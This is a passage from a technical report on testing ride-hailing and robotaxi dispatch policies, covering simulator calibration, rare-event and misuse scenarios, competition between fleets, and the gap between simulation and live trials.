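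Fixed travel times are probably good enough for comparing two matching rules when the fleet is a tiny part of traffic and both rules produce about the same amount of driving. They are a poor choice when a repositioning policy adds many empty miles, when cars gather near a station or stadium, or when the question is how the fleet affects buses and fire engines. A city deciding how many robotaxis to allow needs a simulator in which the fleet changes travel times, because it wants to know the fleet's effect on traffic.

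The obstacle to simulating congestion is computing time. RideGym is fast because it assumes a constant speed for each car, calculates the distance between every pair of road junctions once and then looks up the answers. With congestion, a table of travel times would go out of date as the cars moved. Developers can compromise by training an agent with fixed travel times and running only the final candidates in a traffic simulator. FleetPy also supports a form of congestion feedback that takes less computation, adjusting travel times using an estimated relationship between the amount of traffic in a zone and its speed. This method can represent a general slowdown across a district but not a single blocked street.

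### The dispatch loop and the outcome log

The dispatch loop is the simulator's version of the live matching cycle. Shi and colleagues run it every two simulated seconds, as DiDi does in live operation. The RideGym and FleetPy tests run it once a minute, and Lin and colleagues run it every ten minutes, 300 times DiDi's interval. A long interval gives the algorithm more requests to choose from than a live dispatcher would have, so its pairings can look better than they would be in live operation. It also hides any difference in waiting time shorter than the interval.

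Some simulators make slow algorithms look better than they are. In RideGym, the simulated clock stops until the agent returns its decision, so an algorithm that takes five seconds to decide is not penalized for the delay. Shi and colleagues log each algorithm's running time, so a developer can identify the slow ones.

Another common assumption is that the dispatcher has perfect information. FleetPy keeps the operator's plan separate from what the cars and passengers then do. Without that separation, every simulated trip would go as planned. With it, a developer can test how a dispatcher performs when a drive planned at four minutes takes seven.

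A simulator's outcome log limits what analysts can check afterwards. Shi and colleagues record the total reward, the share of idle drivers, the share of orders fulfilled and the locations of drivers and orders. FleetPy saves a record for every traveller, including those who got no ride, and for every task of every vehicle. With records this detailed, an analyst can compare service by destination or count the cars on one street, which would be impossible with only citywide averages.

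Even a simple measure such as the completion rate can mislead if the simulated period is short. In RideGym's evening test, a rule that sends the nearest car assigned 78.4% of requests but completed only 65.1%. Some passengers with assigned but uncompleted trips were presumably still on the road when the simulated hour ended. Running the simulation longer, or letting trips finish at the end without adding new requests, would separate them from passengers the service had failed.

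### What each platform can test

No platform is best for every purpose, and the differences mostly follow from what its developers wanted to study.

| Simulator | Suitable for | Less suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| DiDi grid, Lin and colleagues | Moving thousands of idle cars between districts | Pick-up times, crowded streets, fast matching |
| Uber's simulator, Chen and Wang | Trying matching and pricing changes before launch | Fairness between individual drivers |
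| Open platform, Feng and colleagues | Matching, repositioning and pricing with impatient passengers | Shared rides, congestion caused by the fleet |
| FleetPy, Engelhardt and colleagues | Shared rides, charging, competing operators | Congestion, when travel times are preset |
| RideGym, Zhao and colleagues | Comparing learning algorithms quickly | Congestion, repositioning, charging |

RideGym's main contribution is a standard interface that lets researchers swap dispatch algorithms while keeping everything else the same. According to its summary, it simulates an hour with thousands of vehicles and tens of thousands of orders in under a minute. The published tests are somewhat smaller, with 1,000 vehicles and either 6,863 or 11,219 orders, and each simulated hour took about 5 to 30 seconds on a desktop computer. This speed matters in practice because training each method took 500 simulated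 hours.

The tests also show that a training choice can reverse a comparison within one simulator. During training, an agent has to try some choices that don't yet score highly, so developers add random noise to the scores. Zhao and colleagues tried two kinds of noise on five learned methods. When the noise forced randomly chosen pairs of car and request into the match, all five methods assigned fewer evening requests than the nearest-car rule, at 71.6% to 76.2% of the total. When the noise was scaled to the spread of the scores, they assigned 78.7% to 87.2%, and all five beat the rule, though some only barely. The kind of noise used is unclear in many earlier papers, so readers can't tell how far those papers' rankings depend on it.

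### Travellers simulated by language models

Recorded trips can't show who would use a service that doesn't exist yet, so some researchers use large language models to simulate travellers. *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026), a review of this research, separates studies in which the model only writes a person's travel diary from those in which a simulator carries out many people's plans and calculates the resulting traffic. A fleet simulator needs the second approach if its travellers are to compete for cars and road space.

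*GTA* (Lämmer, Colley and Ebel, 2026) presents such a system for Berlin. The system draws people from a German travel survey, and a language model writes a short description of each person and a plan for their day. The model then receives the available routes with their lengths and durations, and chooses whether the person walks, cycles, drives or takes public transport.

The shares of trips that 35,769 simulated Berliners made by each means of transport were close to those in the survey. Walking was off by 0.9 percentage points and public transport by 2.0. The root mean squared error, an average that gives extra weight to large misses, was 4.07 points. Trip lengths matched the survey much less well. Only 9.8% of simulated trips were shorter than a kilometre, against 24.4% in the survey, while 44.7% were between 5 and 20 kilometres, against 30.1%. The distribution of trip lengths in every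 other German state is closer to Berlin's than the simulated distribution is.

The results also depended heavily on the language model. When Lämmer and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 with Qwen2.5, another small model, the error in transport shares rose from 4.07 to 11.92. Larger models may do better, but each new one would need its own comparison with the survey.

The researchers ran the full traffic simulation only for the district of Wedding, because SUMO's road network needs many corrections by hand. The simulation produced a morning peak that was later and sharper than in official traffic counts, and almost no night traffic. The simulated people cycled too much and seldom went out at night, which the researchers call "role model behavior". This is a serious fault for a taxi fleet, because an operator relying on these simulated travellers would put too few cars on the road at two in the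 morning.

*Generating Individual Travel Diaries Using Large Language Models* (2025) compares model-written diaries with those of similar people in a household survey, and recommends checks against local travel data before anyone uses the method in operation. Those checks need to be detailed, because *An Agentic Approach for Active Data Collection, Travel Behavior Modeling* (2026) cites earlier work in which simulated survey answers differed from human ones in ways that were hard to detect. For now, travellers simulated by language models can help an operator decide which new services to study, but they can't replace recorded behaviour in calibration.

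### Calibrating against days held back

Calibration means adjusting a simulator until its output resembles recorded operation. Before calibrating, developers should set aside some whole days of records for testing. Trips on the same evening share the same cars and weather, so if developers held back random trips instead, they would be testing the simulator on evenings already used to calibrate it.

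Some of the held-back days should also come later than the rest. Wan and colleagues found that the value of being in a given place at a given time changed considerably between the two halves of their 30 days. The ranking was more stable, with over 80% of pairs of places and times keeping their order. They also found a large difference between weekdays and weekends, so calibrating on weekdays gives little information about Saturday night.

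The developers then use the remaining days to fit the behaviour models, such as the one that estimates the chance of a cancellation at each pick-up time. They feed the requests and fleet schedule of the held-back days into the simulator and run the old dispatch policy. A sound simulator should roughly reproduce the waits, cancellations, completed trips and empty distance of those days, by hour and by district. The developers repeat the run several times with different random numbers to see how much of any mismatch is due to chance.

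The choice of measure affects how demanding this test is. Lin and colleagues compared the value of served orders in each ten-minute interval with DiDi's records and reported an r² of 0.9331, where 1 would be a perfect match. A fairly crude simulator could also get a high r² on this measure, because demand rises and falls in much the same way every day and the simulated orders came from real orders at the same time of day.

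Feng and colleagues calibrated their simulator against the share of time that Hong Kong taxis were occupied, and found an average error of about 17% of the true value. They chose this measure partly because it is not very sensitive to the detailed settings, which made calibration easier. For the same reason, a match is only weak evidence that those settings are right.

The simulator must also be compared with real operation. Wan and colleagues report that their simulator came within 5% of DiDi's official simulator on the share of requests answered and the total value of orders, but both simulators could have the same error.

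### Testing on a past policy change

Even a 17% error is harmless if it affects the old and new policies equally, since only the difference between them matters. But a new policy often changes the conditions that produced the error, so the error may not stay the same.

Suppose that under the old policy the average pick-up took 5 minutes and 10% of passengers cancelled. In simulator A, 10% always cancel. In simulator B, the rate is 2% for each minute of pick-up time. Both reproduce the old average exactly. A new policy sends cars further for better-paid trips, which raises the average pick-up to 8 minutes and the average fare from 10 to 10.50. For every 1,000 matches, the two simulators predict:

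| | Cancelled | Completed | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy, both simulators | 100 | 900 | 9,000 |
| New policy, simulator A | 100 | 900 | 9,450 |
| New policy, simulator B | 160 | 840 | 8,820 |

Simulator A predicts a 5% gain and simulator B a 2% loss, and their fit to the historical data gives no reason to prefer either. More detailed records would help, because some pick-ups took 8 minutes even under the old policy. But those may have happened mostly in the rain, when passengers had few alternatives and accepted the wait. The same wait could lose many more passengers on a dry afternoon.

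A past policy change provides a better test. Suppose the operator once allowed longer pick-up times, which raised the average from 5 to 6 minutes. Simulator A predicts that cancellations stayed at 10%, and simulator B predicts that they rose to 12%. If the records show 11.8%, B is much closer. The developers should fit the simulator only to data from before the change and record its prediction before they look at the result. If they then adjust the simulator to match the result, they need another past change for the next test.

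The size of the real effect may also be uncertain. If the longer pick-ups began in December, cold weather could have changed cancellations too. The effect is easier to separate from other causes if the operator introduced the change through a controlled trial.

One successful prediction supports the simulator only for changes of a similar kind and size. Lin and colleagues calibrated theirs against a service without fleet management and then used it to reposition thousands of cars, so the calibration did not test what happens when those cars arrive. Calibration also has to be repeated. Chen and Wang note that Uber's behaviour models become less accurate as traffic patterns change. An operator replacing human drivers with robotaxis may have no comparable change in its records, and the live service will then be the first test of the simulator's prediction.

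## Testing rare events, shifted demand and misuse in simulation

A simulator calibrated on past records mostly reproduces ordinary days, and a good average over ordinary days is weak evidence of safety. If a fleet blocks a fire station for 30 minutes on one day of the year, the average blocking time over the year rises by only about 5 seconds a day, which nobody would notice. A short test may also miss the bad day. If such a day occurs about once in 200 days, a test on 30 random days has an 86% chance of not including one.

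A fragile policy may also perform as well as a sound one on ordinary days. *Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee* (2025) simulated 18,000 ride-hailing cars using data from Shenzhen. In a quiet area outside the centre, every policy served every request on a normal day. The researchers then raised the number of requests there to 1,300, as a concert might. Simple repositioning rules served only 30–40% of these requests, while learned policies that had to keep cars spread across the city served 70–85%. A learned policy trained only for profit did worst, because it had matched its cars so closely to normal demand that very few were nearby.

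### Scenarios, measures and thresholds

An operator therefore needs a scenario set, which is a list of abnormal situations to run every candidate policy through before release. The operator should set a measure and a failure threshold for each scenario before the first run. Otherwise it can choose a measure afterwards that makes the policy look safe. In the Shenzhen study, the share of zones with at least one free car stayed high under the learned policies with the spreading rule, even when the researchers raised the surge to 5,200 requests and no policy could serve half of them. That measure doesn't account for how many people are waiting in each zone.

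The thresholds below are illustrative. A real operator would have to agree some of them with the city and its fire service.

| Scenario | Change in the simulator | Measure | The policy fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden demand | A quiet district sends ten times its usual requests | Share served there; cars on the fullest street | Under 70% get a car, or any street holds more than six cars |
| Slow drift | Commuters gradually move to a new business district | Average wait in each district | Any district waits over 10% longer than under a freshly trained policy |
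| Road closure | A main road shuts without warning | Cars sent down the closed road | It sends any car there over a minute after the first report |
| Lost signals | Traffic lights or mobile data fail across a district | Time that stopped cars wait for help | Any car waits over two minutes in a traffic lane |
| Delayed or missing location data | Positions arrive a minute late, or not at all | Age of the position behind each match | Any match relies on a position over 30 seconds old |
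| Mass vehicle stop | A fifth of the fleet stops within a minute | Time that emergency routes stay blocked | Any such route stays blocked for over five minutes |

A surge test should leave the dispatcher enough cars to succeed in at least some runs, so that a failure can't be blamed on a shortage. *LLM-ODDR* does this with 300 cars and two artificial surges, at 10:00 in one zone and 18:00 in another, and reports that conventional dispatchers still completed fewer orders. In larger surges, poor service is unavoidable, and the street limit becomes the more useful measure, because the agent shouldn't respond to a stadium crowd by filling the only road out with cars.

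*Atomic Proximal Policy Optimization for Electric Robo-Taxi Dispatch and Charger Allocation* (2025) tests slow drift by comparing a 300-car policy trained on July demand in Manhattan with policies retrained for June, August and September. The performance gap measures what the operator loses by not updating the policy. But the test uses demand averaged over a month's workdays, so a policy could pass it and still fail on a day with unusual demand.

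A closure test can easily be too mild. *RAST-MoE-RL* (2025) picks stretches of 5 to 12 road segments and multiplies the travel time of trips through them by between 1.5 and 3. This is more like a crash that slows traffic than a closed road, since every car still gets through. Its test for bad weather multiplies all travel times by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, so traffic is faster than usual about half the time. A dispatch system should also be able to obey a new closure without retraining. In *Robo-taxi Fleet Coordination at Scale via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), as in the system of Nguyen and colleagues, an optimiser turns the agent's proposals into a plan, so the operator can add a limit to the optimiser at any time.

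Missing location data can cause crowding. If cars in a district stop reporting their positions, the dispatcher may count no cars there and send replacements, leaving the district with twice as many as it needs. Late data causes smaller errors. A car at 23 km/h travels almost 400 metres in a minute, so if its reported position is a minute old, it may already have passed the passenger.

Dark traffic lights and mass stops are common-cause failures, in which one fault or event disables many vehicles at once, as in the San Francisco blackout and the Wuhan stoppage. To test for such failures, a simulator must keep the stopped cars on the road and let them delay other vehicles, so it cannot use preset travel times.

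The operator should repeat each scenario many times and count failures instead of averaging the results. Even after 100 runs without a failure, the true failure rate in that scenario could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Real events also combine several scenarios. Gazetteer SF describes a July 4 in San Francisco when some Waymo cars lost battery power and needed towing, while others made errors that backed up traffic for blocks. Waymo said unplanned road closures contributed to the congestion. A fleet could pass separate tests for crowds, closures and low batteries and still fail when they occur together, because cars stuck in a jam can't reach the depot to charge.

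### Sudden and gradual drift in MobiWave

An operator can update the agent when demand changes, but an update based on a few odd days may make the agent worse. *MobiWave* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2027) proposes a way to update a repositioning policy while it runs. The software compares recent conditions with similar past ones and gives more weight to differences that matter for dispatch. If the total difference passes a threshold, the software retrains the layers of the neural network that the change affects most and freezes the others.

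The researchers tested the whole system on taxi records from Manhattan and Hangzhou and on an artificial city, a 20-by-20 grid with 60 cars. The Manhattan records cover 350 taxis and 6,317 requests over four hours, and the Hangzhou records cover 9,041 taxis and over 15 million requests over 30 days. The main measure is the share of vehicle time without a passenger, including time waiting and driving to pick-ups. MobiWave's share was 30.2% in Manhattan, where the best of eleven alternatives had 32.4%, and 38.5% in Hangzhou, where the best alternative had 40.7%. The Manhattan result is based on little data. The researchers split the records in time order in the ratio 6:3:1, so if they tested on the last part, as is usual, the Manhattan test covered 24 minutes.

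The result without drift is identical to the grid result, so the drift tests seem to use only the grid. For sudden drift, the researchers added a local shock to demand or travel times, like one an accident or heavy rain might cause. For gradual drift, they shifted commuting smoothly to a new pattern. They also changed the road network, removed and restored a recurring event, and took vehicles out of service. Each test had a matched control with the same random seed and the same events except for the change being tested. No policy received the time of the change in advance.

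| Test | Empty time, frozen policy | Empty time, updated policy | Gain from updating (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | 32.33% | 29.19% | 3.14 |
| Sudden | 31.30% | 28.66% | 2.64 |
| Gradual | 31.27% | 28.45% | 2.82 |
| Road network | 30.31% | 27.35% | 2.96 |
| Recurring event | 32.44% | 29.55% | 2.89 |
| Fewer vehicles | 30.85% | 28.02% | 2.83 |

MobiWave's updates beat the frozen policy and seven other update methods in every test. But it is doubtful that the updates were repairing damage from drift. The frozen policy did slightly better in four of the five drift tests than in the control, where nothing had changed, and updating helped most in the control. Perhaps the frozen policy just needed more training.

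Empty time may also fail to show harm to passengers. When requests surge or cars are removed from the fleet, the cars in service spend less time empty, but passengers wait longer. Han and colleagues define a recovery time, the number of steps until performance returns to within 5% of the control, but their drift comparison reports only empty time. Waiting times and unserved requests would be better measures for a safety test.

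### Checking an update before release

MobiWave's most useful idea for safety is the check that each policy update must pass. The system trains a candidate policy on the earlier part of the recent data, then replays the later part twice, once with the candidate and once with the current policy. Both runs start with the same cars in the same places and use the same requests and travel times. The candidate replaces the current policy only if its reward is higher by a set margin and no monitored service or safety measure worsens beyond a set tolerance. When Han and colleagues removed this check, profit rose by 0.9% but average waits grew by 5.7%.

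In *Regime-Calibrated Fleet Repositioning with a Spatial Queue-Regret Decomposition*, Kumar and Tiwari (2026) keep the policy fixed and change its forecast. They divide New York taxi trips from January and June 2024 into 373 four-hour blocks. Their software finds past blocks that resemble current demand and blends them into a forecast, and an optimiser moves idle cars to match it. A small neural network learns how much weight to give each of six kinds of similarity. An early version became better at ranking similar blocks but made simulated waits longer, so they selected the final version by its effect on waits.

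Over eight scenarios with ten runs each, the average wait was 82.3 seconds with the learned weights and 85.3 seconds with weights set by hand. The difference was much larger in some scenarios. On the evening of New Year's Eve, the learned weights cut the wait from 91.5 to 72.5 seconds, but at midday on a weekend they raised it from 63.6 to 81.2 seconds. An operator that looked only at the average would approve the longer weekend wait along with the shorter New Year's Eve wait.

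The study also suggests a way to set realistic thresholds. On recorded requests from the New Year's Eve morning, a simple optimiser left riders waiting 153.4 seconds on average. A version given future requests in advance reduced this only to 153.0 seconds, so better forecasts would hardly have helped that morning. To meet a threshold of 120 seconds, the operator would have needed more cars or a different method of control.

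Kumar and Tiwari's system can adapt without a software release, but only to conditions that resemble those in its library. Their study doesn't test updates to a released policy. MobiWave does, and operators could use a similar check. However, the check relies on recent data, which rarely include a rare event. An updated policy trained on two quiet weeks could pass a test on the third and still handle a stadium crowd worse than before. The operator should therefore rerun the full scenario set before accepting an update, which makes continuous learning much slower and more expensive.

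### False and coordinated bookings

People can also cause failures deliberately. On 1 September 2022, attackers placed bulk orders that sent taxis to Moscow's Fili district. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Anonymous claims responsibility for Moscow traffic jam tied to app exploit*, Yandex Taxi confirmed that several dozen drivers had received the orders, and it later said it had reworked its routing algorithm. Social media posts claimed the attackers had ordered every available taxi, far more than the company's count. According to Carscoops, a Yandex spokesperson said the problem lasted about an hour. The attackers' method is less clear. Newsweek describes a break-in through a technical vulnerability, which Yandex said it had fixed. The hacker collective Anonymous claimed responsibility, but these reports don't confirm the claim.

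In July 2025, software engineer Riley Walz gathered 50 people at a long dead-end street in San Francisco at dusk, and they all ordered a Waymo at once, which didn't require breaking into Waymo's systems. Nobody took the ride, and SFist (2025) reports that each person paid a $5 charge. Waymo shut down service in the immediate area, according to Bedigan (2025), and Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered*, adds that rides stayed off until the next morning. The details come mostly from Walz, and Waymo did not respond to Hong's request for comment.

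A limit on vehicles per street would have contained the San Francisco incident, but a limit on bookings per account would have done nothing, because each person made only one. With a limit of six vehicles, counting those already on their way, the seventh person would have had to wait or walk to another pick-up point. The same kind of limit per district would probably have reduced the jam in Moscow. A limit per account might also have helped there, but only if the orders came from a few accounts. The district limit should run outside the dispatch software so that someone who breaks into the dispatcher can't switch it off.

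If the number of cars allowed on each street is limited, a few false bookings could fill a street's limit and keep genuine passengers from getting a car. The operator can reduce this problem by freeing the place as soon as a passenger fails to appear and by offering pick-ups on nearby streets. Simulated tests should therefore mix false bookings with real ones, and measure both the largest number of cars on any street and the share of genuine requests that go unserved. Cancellation charges are a weak defence, since the San Francisco stunt cost its participants about $250 in total.

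Where fares rise automatically when cars are scarce, drivers can also log off together to create a shortage, then return once the fare has gone up. To test for this, a developer can take a share of the simulated drivers in one district offline at the same time and measure how far and how fast the fare rises. Limiting how fast fares can rise would make the tactic less profitable, but it would also delay the response to a real shortage. Automatic penalties for drivers are a worse remedy because many drivers log off together for innocent reasons, such as the end of a shift.

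### Several learned fleets in one city

Most developers train a dispatch agent as if its fleet were the only one in the city. When two operators share a city, each fleet changes the waits, prices and traffic that the other's agent learned from. Suppose a stadium usually produces 40 requests after a match, and each operator's agent has learned to send 40 cars. Eighty cars arrive, and half drive away empty. If both agents then learn to stop sending cars there, the next crowd will have too few.

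Toft, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Multi-Operator Reinforcement Learning for Joint Pricing and Fleet Rebalancing*, used taxi records to simulate an evening hour in three places. They compared a single operator with two competing operators that had the same number of cars in total. Each operator's agent set fares and repositioned idle cars to maximise that operator's profit. The agent had data on the other operator's prices but not on its cars.

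| | Average wait, one operator | Average wait, two operators | Requests served, one operator | Requests served, two operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 1.6 min | 1.9 min | 76% | 64% |
| Washington DC | 0.6 min | 1.7 min | 93% | 78% |
| Southern Manhattan | 1.7 min | 2.0 min | 80% | 68% |

Competition lowered fares in all three places, by about a quarter in San Francisco. The lower fares attracted more requests than the cars could handle. Together, the two operators served slightly more people than one did but left many more without a ride. A city that judged competition only by fares or completed trips would miss this increase in unserved riders.

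The two agents learned together from the start, over 150,000 simulated episodes, so each had time to adapt to the other. A real operator may face a rival that its agent did not encounter in training, or one that changes its policy overnight. Developers can test for this by pairing the finished agent with unfamiliar rivals, such as an older version of itself or a company that suddenly halves its fares. They should also simulate a rival's whole fleet stopping. The rival's passengers would all turn to the remaining operator while the stopped cars slowed its own vehicles. Toft and colleagues use fixed travel times, so their simulator couldn't show this slowdown.

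Limits on vehicle numbers have to cover all fleets together. *Strategic Dispatching Equilibrium under Competition in Multi-Regional Ride-Hailing Markets* (2026) models a regulator's cap on the combined number of vehicles of two companies. A limit for a single street must also apply to the combined number, because two operators that each keep to six cars may still put twelve on the street.

Some fleets might profit from making traffic unpredictable. *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* (Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski, 2026) simulates 200 car owners who travel on two equal routes and choose each day whether to drive themselves or let a company drive and route their car. The companies earn money according to market share. A single company gained customers by randomly changing which route it crowded, because people who drove themselves could no longer tell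 which would be faster. With two companies, the results were mixed. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in theory.

This is a toy model of privately owned cars, not evidence that any taxi operator behaves this way, but it is a reason to measure how much a fleet changes other people's travel times from day to day. Jamróz and colleagues suggest including everyone's average travel time in the companies' objective, because random routing was less effective when they did so.

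### Failures missing from the simulator

A simulator can reveal only failures that arise from what its builders modelled. It cannot show that a dispatch policy delays fire engines if it has none, or that fifty cars would get stuck in a dead-end street if its cars can always turn round. Software can search thousands of combinations of demand surges, road closures and faults, and may find a dangerous one that nobody had thought of, but it can only combine factors the simulator already contains.

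Records of real incidents, including those at other companies, are the best source of new scenarios. The Moscow attack was public knowledge almost three years before the San Francisco booking stunt, so a robotaxi operator could have tested its fleet against many false orders at once. For a failure with no precedent, an operator has to rely on noticing it in live service and being able to stop the fleet.

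## Moving from simulation to live trials

A policy that passes its simulated scenarios still has to work with real passengers, cars and data. An operator can introduce it in stages, so early mistakes affect few people. The criteria below are illustrative.

| Stage | What happens | Evidence needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Logged data | Engineers compare the policy's predictions with recorded outcomes | It predicts acceptance and cancellation on held-back days better than the current model |
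| Silent running | The policy receives live data, but its decisions go only to a log | It meets the time limit, breaks no hard limit and seldom relies on old data |
| Small live trial | The policy directs one market part of the time | Waits and completed trips don't get worse, and no safety incident remains unexplained |
| Wider release | The policy takes over more markets, a few at a time | Each new kind of market repeats the trial's result |
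| Rollback | The old policy takes over again | Engineers have rehearsed the switch and know how long the fleet takes to recover |

Rollback is last in the table, but it has to be ready before the first live trial.

### Estimating a policy from logged data

Logs record only what happened under the old policy. If the old policy made some choices at random, with known probabilities, analysts can reweight the records to estimate how a new policy would have done:

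estimate = average of [ reward × (chance that the new policy makes the recorded choice ÷ chance that the old policy made it) ]

If the old policy chose the more distant of two cars 20% of the time and the new one would choose it 60% of the time, each record of that choice counts three times.

This method has two problems in dispatch. A dispatcher that always picks the highest total weight makes no random choices, so the logs don't show how the pairs it never picked would have turned out. Each match also changes which cars are free later, so the analyst has to multiply the ratios along a chain of decisions. If the ratio is 3 at each of ten decisions, a single record would count 59,049 times, and a few lucky evenings would determine the estimate.

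Logs are more useful for testing the predictions that go into each match. Lyu and colleagues trained ProfiLLM, a DiDi system that adds behavioural profiles written by a language model, on 38 days of records from each of three Brazilian cities and tested it on five other days. They measured AUC, which for cancellations is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen cancelled trip a higher cancellation risk than a randomly chosen trip that went ahead. In City A, the profiles raised the AUC for passenger cancellations by 6.02% compared with a model that used only numerical data such as price and distance.

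The same test identified bad profiles. When the researchers used another language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, without their method for selecting useful profiles, the AUC for completed trips in City B fell by 7.57%. An operator could reject that version before any passenger encountered it.

### The simulation gap in City A

City A is a medium-sized market with about 12,000 active drivers, where cars are scarce. DiDi's replay simulator is more realistic than most. It re-runs five days of orders and driver availability, matches every two seconds, and gets pick-up times from the company's live routing service. For each match, it randomly determines whether the driver accepts, whether the driver then cancels, and whether the passenger cancels. Failed orders return to the queue for up to three minutes.

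Even so, the simulated gains were much larger than those in the 14-day live trial.

| Measure | Gain in simulation | Gain in live trial |
|---|---|---|
| Gross booking value (total price of trips) | 4.02% | 0.47% |
| Completion rate | 6.03% | 0.33% |

This difference, called the simulation gap, is about ninefold for booking value and eighteenfold for completion, so an operator can't correct simulated results by dividing them all by the same number.

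Lyu and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the simulator's use of the same model to score possible matches and to draw their outcomes. Suppose a request can go to driver X or driver Y, and both actually complete 80% of such trips, but the model estimates 90% for X and 70% for Y. The new policy always picks X and, because the simulator uses the same estimates, completes 90% of trips in simulation. A rule that ignores the estimates picks each driver half the time and completes 80%. The simulation therefore shows a gain of 10 percentage points that would not appear on the street. Calibration against the old policy wouldn't reveal the error, because the two wrong estimates average to the true 80%.

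An operator can reduce this problem by drawing the outcomes from a separate model fitted to data from different days. The two models may still share some errors if they use the same kinds of data.

The researchers also mention conditions that the simulator leaves out, such as drivers who work for several platforms, sudden changes in demand and other experiments running at the same time. The choice of comparison probably matters too, because the simulated gain is measured against matching by pick-up distance alone, and the study doesn't describe the policy that ProfiLLM replaced in the live trial. If that policy was DiDi's normal dispatcher, it was harder to beat. In the City A simulation, an older learned method gained 2.24% over matching by pick-up distance. Against a control that good, ProfiLLM's simulated gain would be about 1.7%, less than four times the live result.

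The live result is uncertain. After five days, the trial showed gains of 0.36% in booking value and 0.16% in completion rate. Lyu and colleagues read the larger 14-day figures as a sign of a lasting benefit, but an estimate that doubles in nine days may just be noisy. They don't say whether the trial divided users into groups or alternated policies over time, which affects how far readers can trust the result.

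### Whether simulation ranks methods correctly

Lyu and colleagues conclude that the simulator reliably predicts the direction of an effect and the ranking of methods, but not the size of the effect. In the live trial, booking value, completions and cancellations all moved in the predicted direction, which supports the first claim. The trial couldn't test the ranking because only one new method ran live, so the researchers rely on earlier work for that claim, including a study of recommender systems.

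The shared model is also a reason to doubt the ranking. If the simulator scores each method using that method's own predictions, exaggerated predictions can raise a method's rank. The Qwen profiles that made predictions worse in City B still increased booking value by 2.08% in simulation, compared with 1.87% for the older learned method. That order may be correct, since poor predictions can still help a matcher, but a simulator with this flaw can't confirm it.

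DiDi's earlier trial of an online-learning dispatcher allows a partial check, because Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues report both simulated and live results for two large cities.

| | Income, simulated | Income, live | Completion rate, simulated | Completion rate, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City I | +4.28% | +1.98% | +3.57% | +0.26% |
| City II | +1.36% | +1.26% | +1.64% | +0.68% |

The researchers call the simulation fairly realistic because its results point in the same direction as those of the live trial. But the simulation predicted a larger rise in completion rate in City I than in City II, while in the live trial the rise was larger in City II. This doesn't refute the claim about ranking methods, because the comparison is between cities and the live version was simpler than the simulated one. A proper test would run two or three methods live, including one that ranks low in simulation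 but passes every safety check.

### Silent running and faults at integration

During silent running, the new policy receives live requests and vehicle positions while the old policy still directs the cars. Engineers can check whether the new policy produces instructions within its allotted 200 milliseconds at rush hour, how often they differ from the old policy's, and whether any would break a hard limit.

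Engineers can't observe the consequences of the silent policy's decisions, because no car follows them. If the policy picks a car for a trip, the car doesn't move, and the policy may pick it again two seconds later for someone else, so a running count of cars sent to each street would soon be far too high. Engineers therefore have to judge each dispatch cycle separately, or pass the decisions to a simulator that moves the cars.

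Connecting a policy to the live service can also reveal that data it needs is not readily available. DiDi's online-learning dispatcher had a component that updated, every minute, the minimum probability of success a match needed to be considered. This worked in simulation, but DiDi's live systems had no simple way to supply up-to-date completion rates, so the company left the component out of the live version.

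A simplified model of the service can also cause problems. Lyft may switch a driver to a different rider after making a match, or assign the next rider before the current one gets out. Azagirre and colleagues report that an early version of their learned dispatcher did not account for some of the service's complexities and recommended poor matches in a considerable number of cases.

Stale data are harder to find because each decision looks correct given the information the software had. The dispatcher may assign a car that went offline a moment earlier, and the log will record only a failed match. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Reinforcement Learning-Based Industrial Dispatching through Execution Semantics* (Hoss and Klarmann, 2026) proposes a remedy for factories, where dispatch means choosing which job a machine does next.

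The software sits between the policy and the factory. When a machine becomes free, the software takes a fixed snapshot of the available data so that the policy doesn't mix old and new information. It offers the policy only jobs that are physically possible and permitted by the factory's records. If an important update arrives before the decision takes effect, the software cancels the decision and takes a new snapshot. Constant updates could make it start over indefinitely, so it can fall back on a simple rule or a human operator.

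The software then keeps four separate records of each decision: what the policy chose, whether the factory's systems accepted it, what physically happened, and whether a person intervened. The policy was at fault if the snapshot already contained the reason for a failure; otherwise, the data were late or incomplete.

Hoss and Klarmann tested this in a simulation of a single machine, with 50 runs for each condition. The average lateness of jobs, weighted by priority, fell from 12.1 to 1.1 with short delays in the data and from 11.2 to 6.4 with moderate delays. With long delays it hardly changed, from 13.7 to 13.1, because most updates arrived after the decision had taken effect. Invalid decisions fell from 61.8 to 48.7 per run with moderate delays.

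As in the factory with long delays, cancelling decisions before they take effect would usually catch few errors in a taxi dispatcher that decides in a fifth of a second, so the operator would also need to reject outdated position data and recheck each match while the car is on its way. The four records would still help, particularly in a robotaxi fleet, where engineers need to tell whether an instruction was bad or the car didn't carry it out.

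### Why dividing passengers into two groups misleads

Many companies test a change with an A/B test, in which they give it to half their users, chosen at random, and compare the two groups. The test assumes that the treatment of one group doesn't affect the other. In dispatch, this assumption fails because the groups usually share the same cars, a problem called interference.

Suppose each group has 100 requests and the two groups share 150 drivers, each of whom can complete one trip. The new policy assigns drivers a little sooner, so its group gets 80 trips and the old policy's group gets the remaining 70. The trial shows a gain of 14% (80 trips against 70), but the operator would complete 150 trips in total whether it used the old policy, the new policy or both.

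Interference can also hide a real gain. Azagirre and colleagues expected their dispatcher to spread drivers better across the city, which would help passengers in both groups, so a comparison between the groups would miss much of the benefit. An operator can't correct for interference by assuming that the error always goes in the same direction.

The same problem affects measures of harm. If the new policy crowds a street and delays cars serving both groups, both groups will wait longer, and the comparison may show no difference.

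### Switchback experiments and block length

A switchback experiment alternates the whole city between the new policy and the old one in blocks of time, rather than splitting the cars between them. The analyst then compares the blocks.

The blocks still affect one another because cars stay where the last policy left them, an effect called carry-over. Suppose the new policy would raise the completion rate by 4 percentage points once the market settled, but the gain builds steadily over two hours and takes two hours to fade after the switch back. The table shows what a two-week trial would measure.

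| Block length | Number of blocks | Measured gain, all data | Data left after discarding each block's first two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 168 | 0 points | None |
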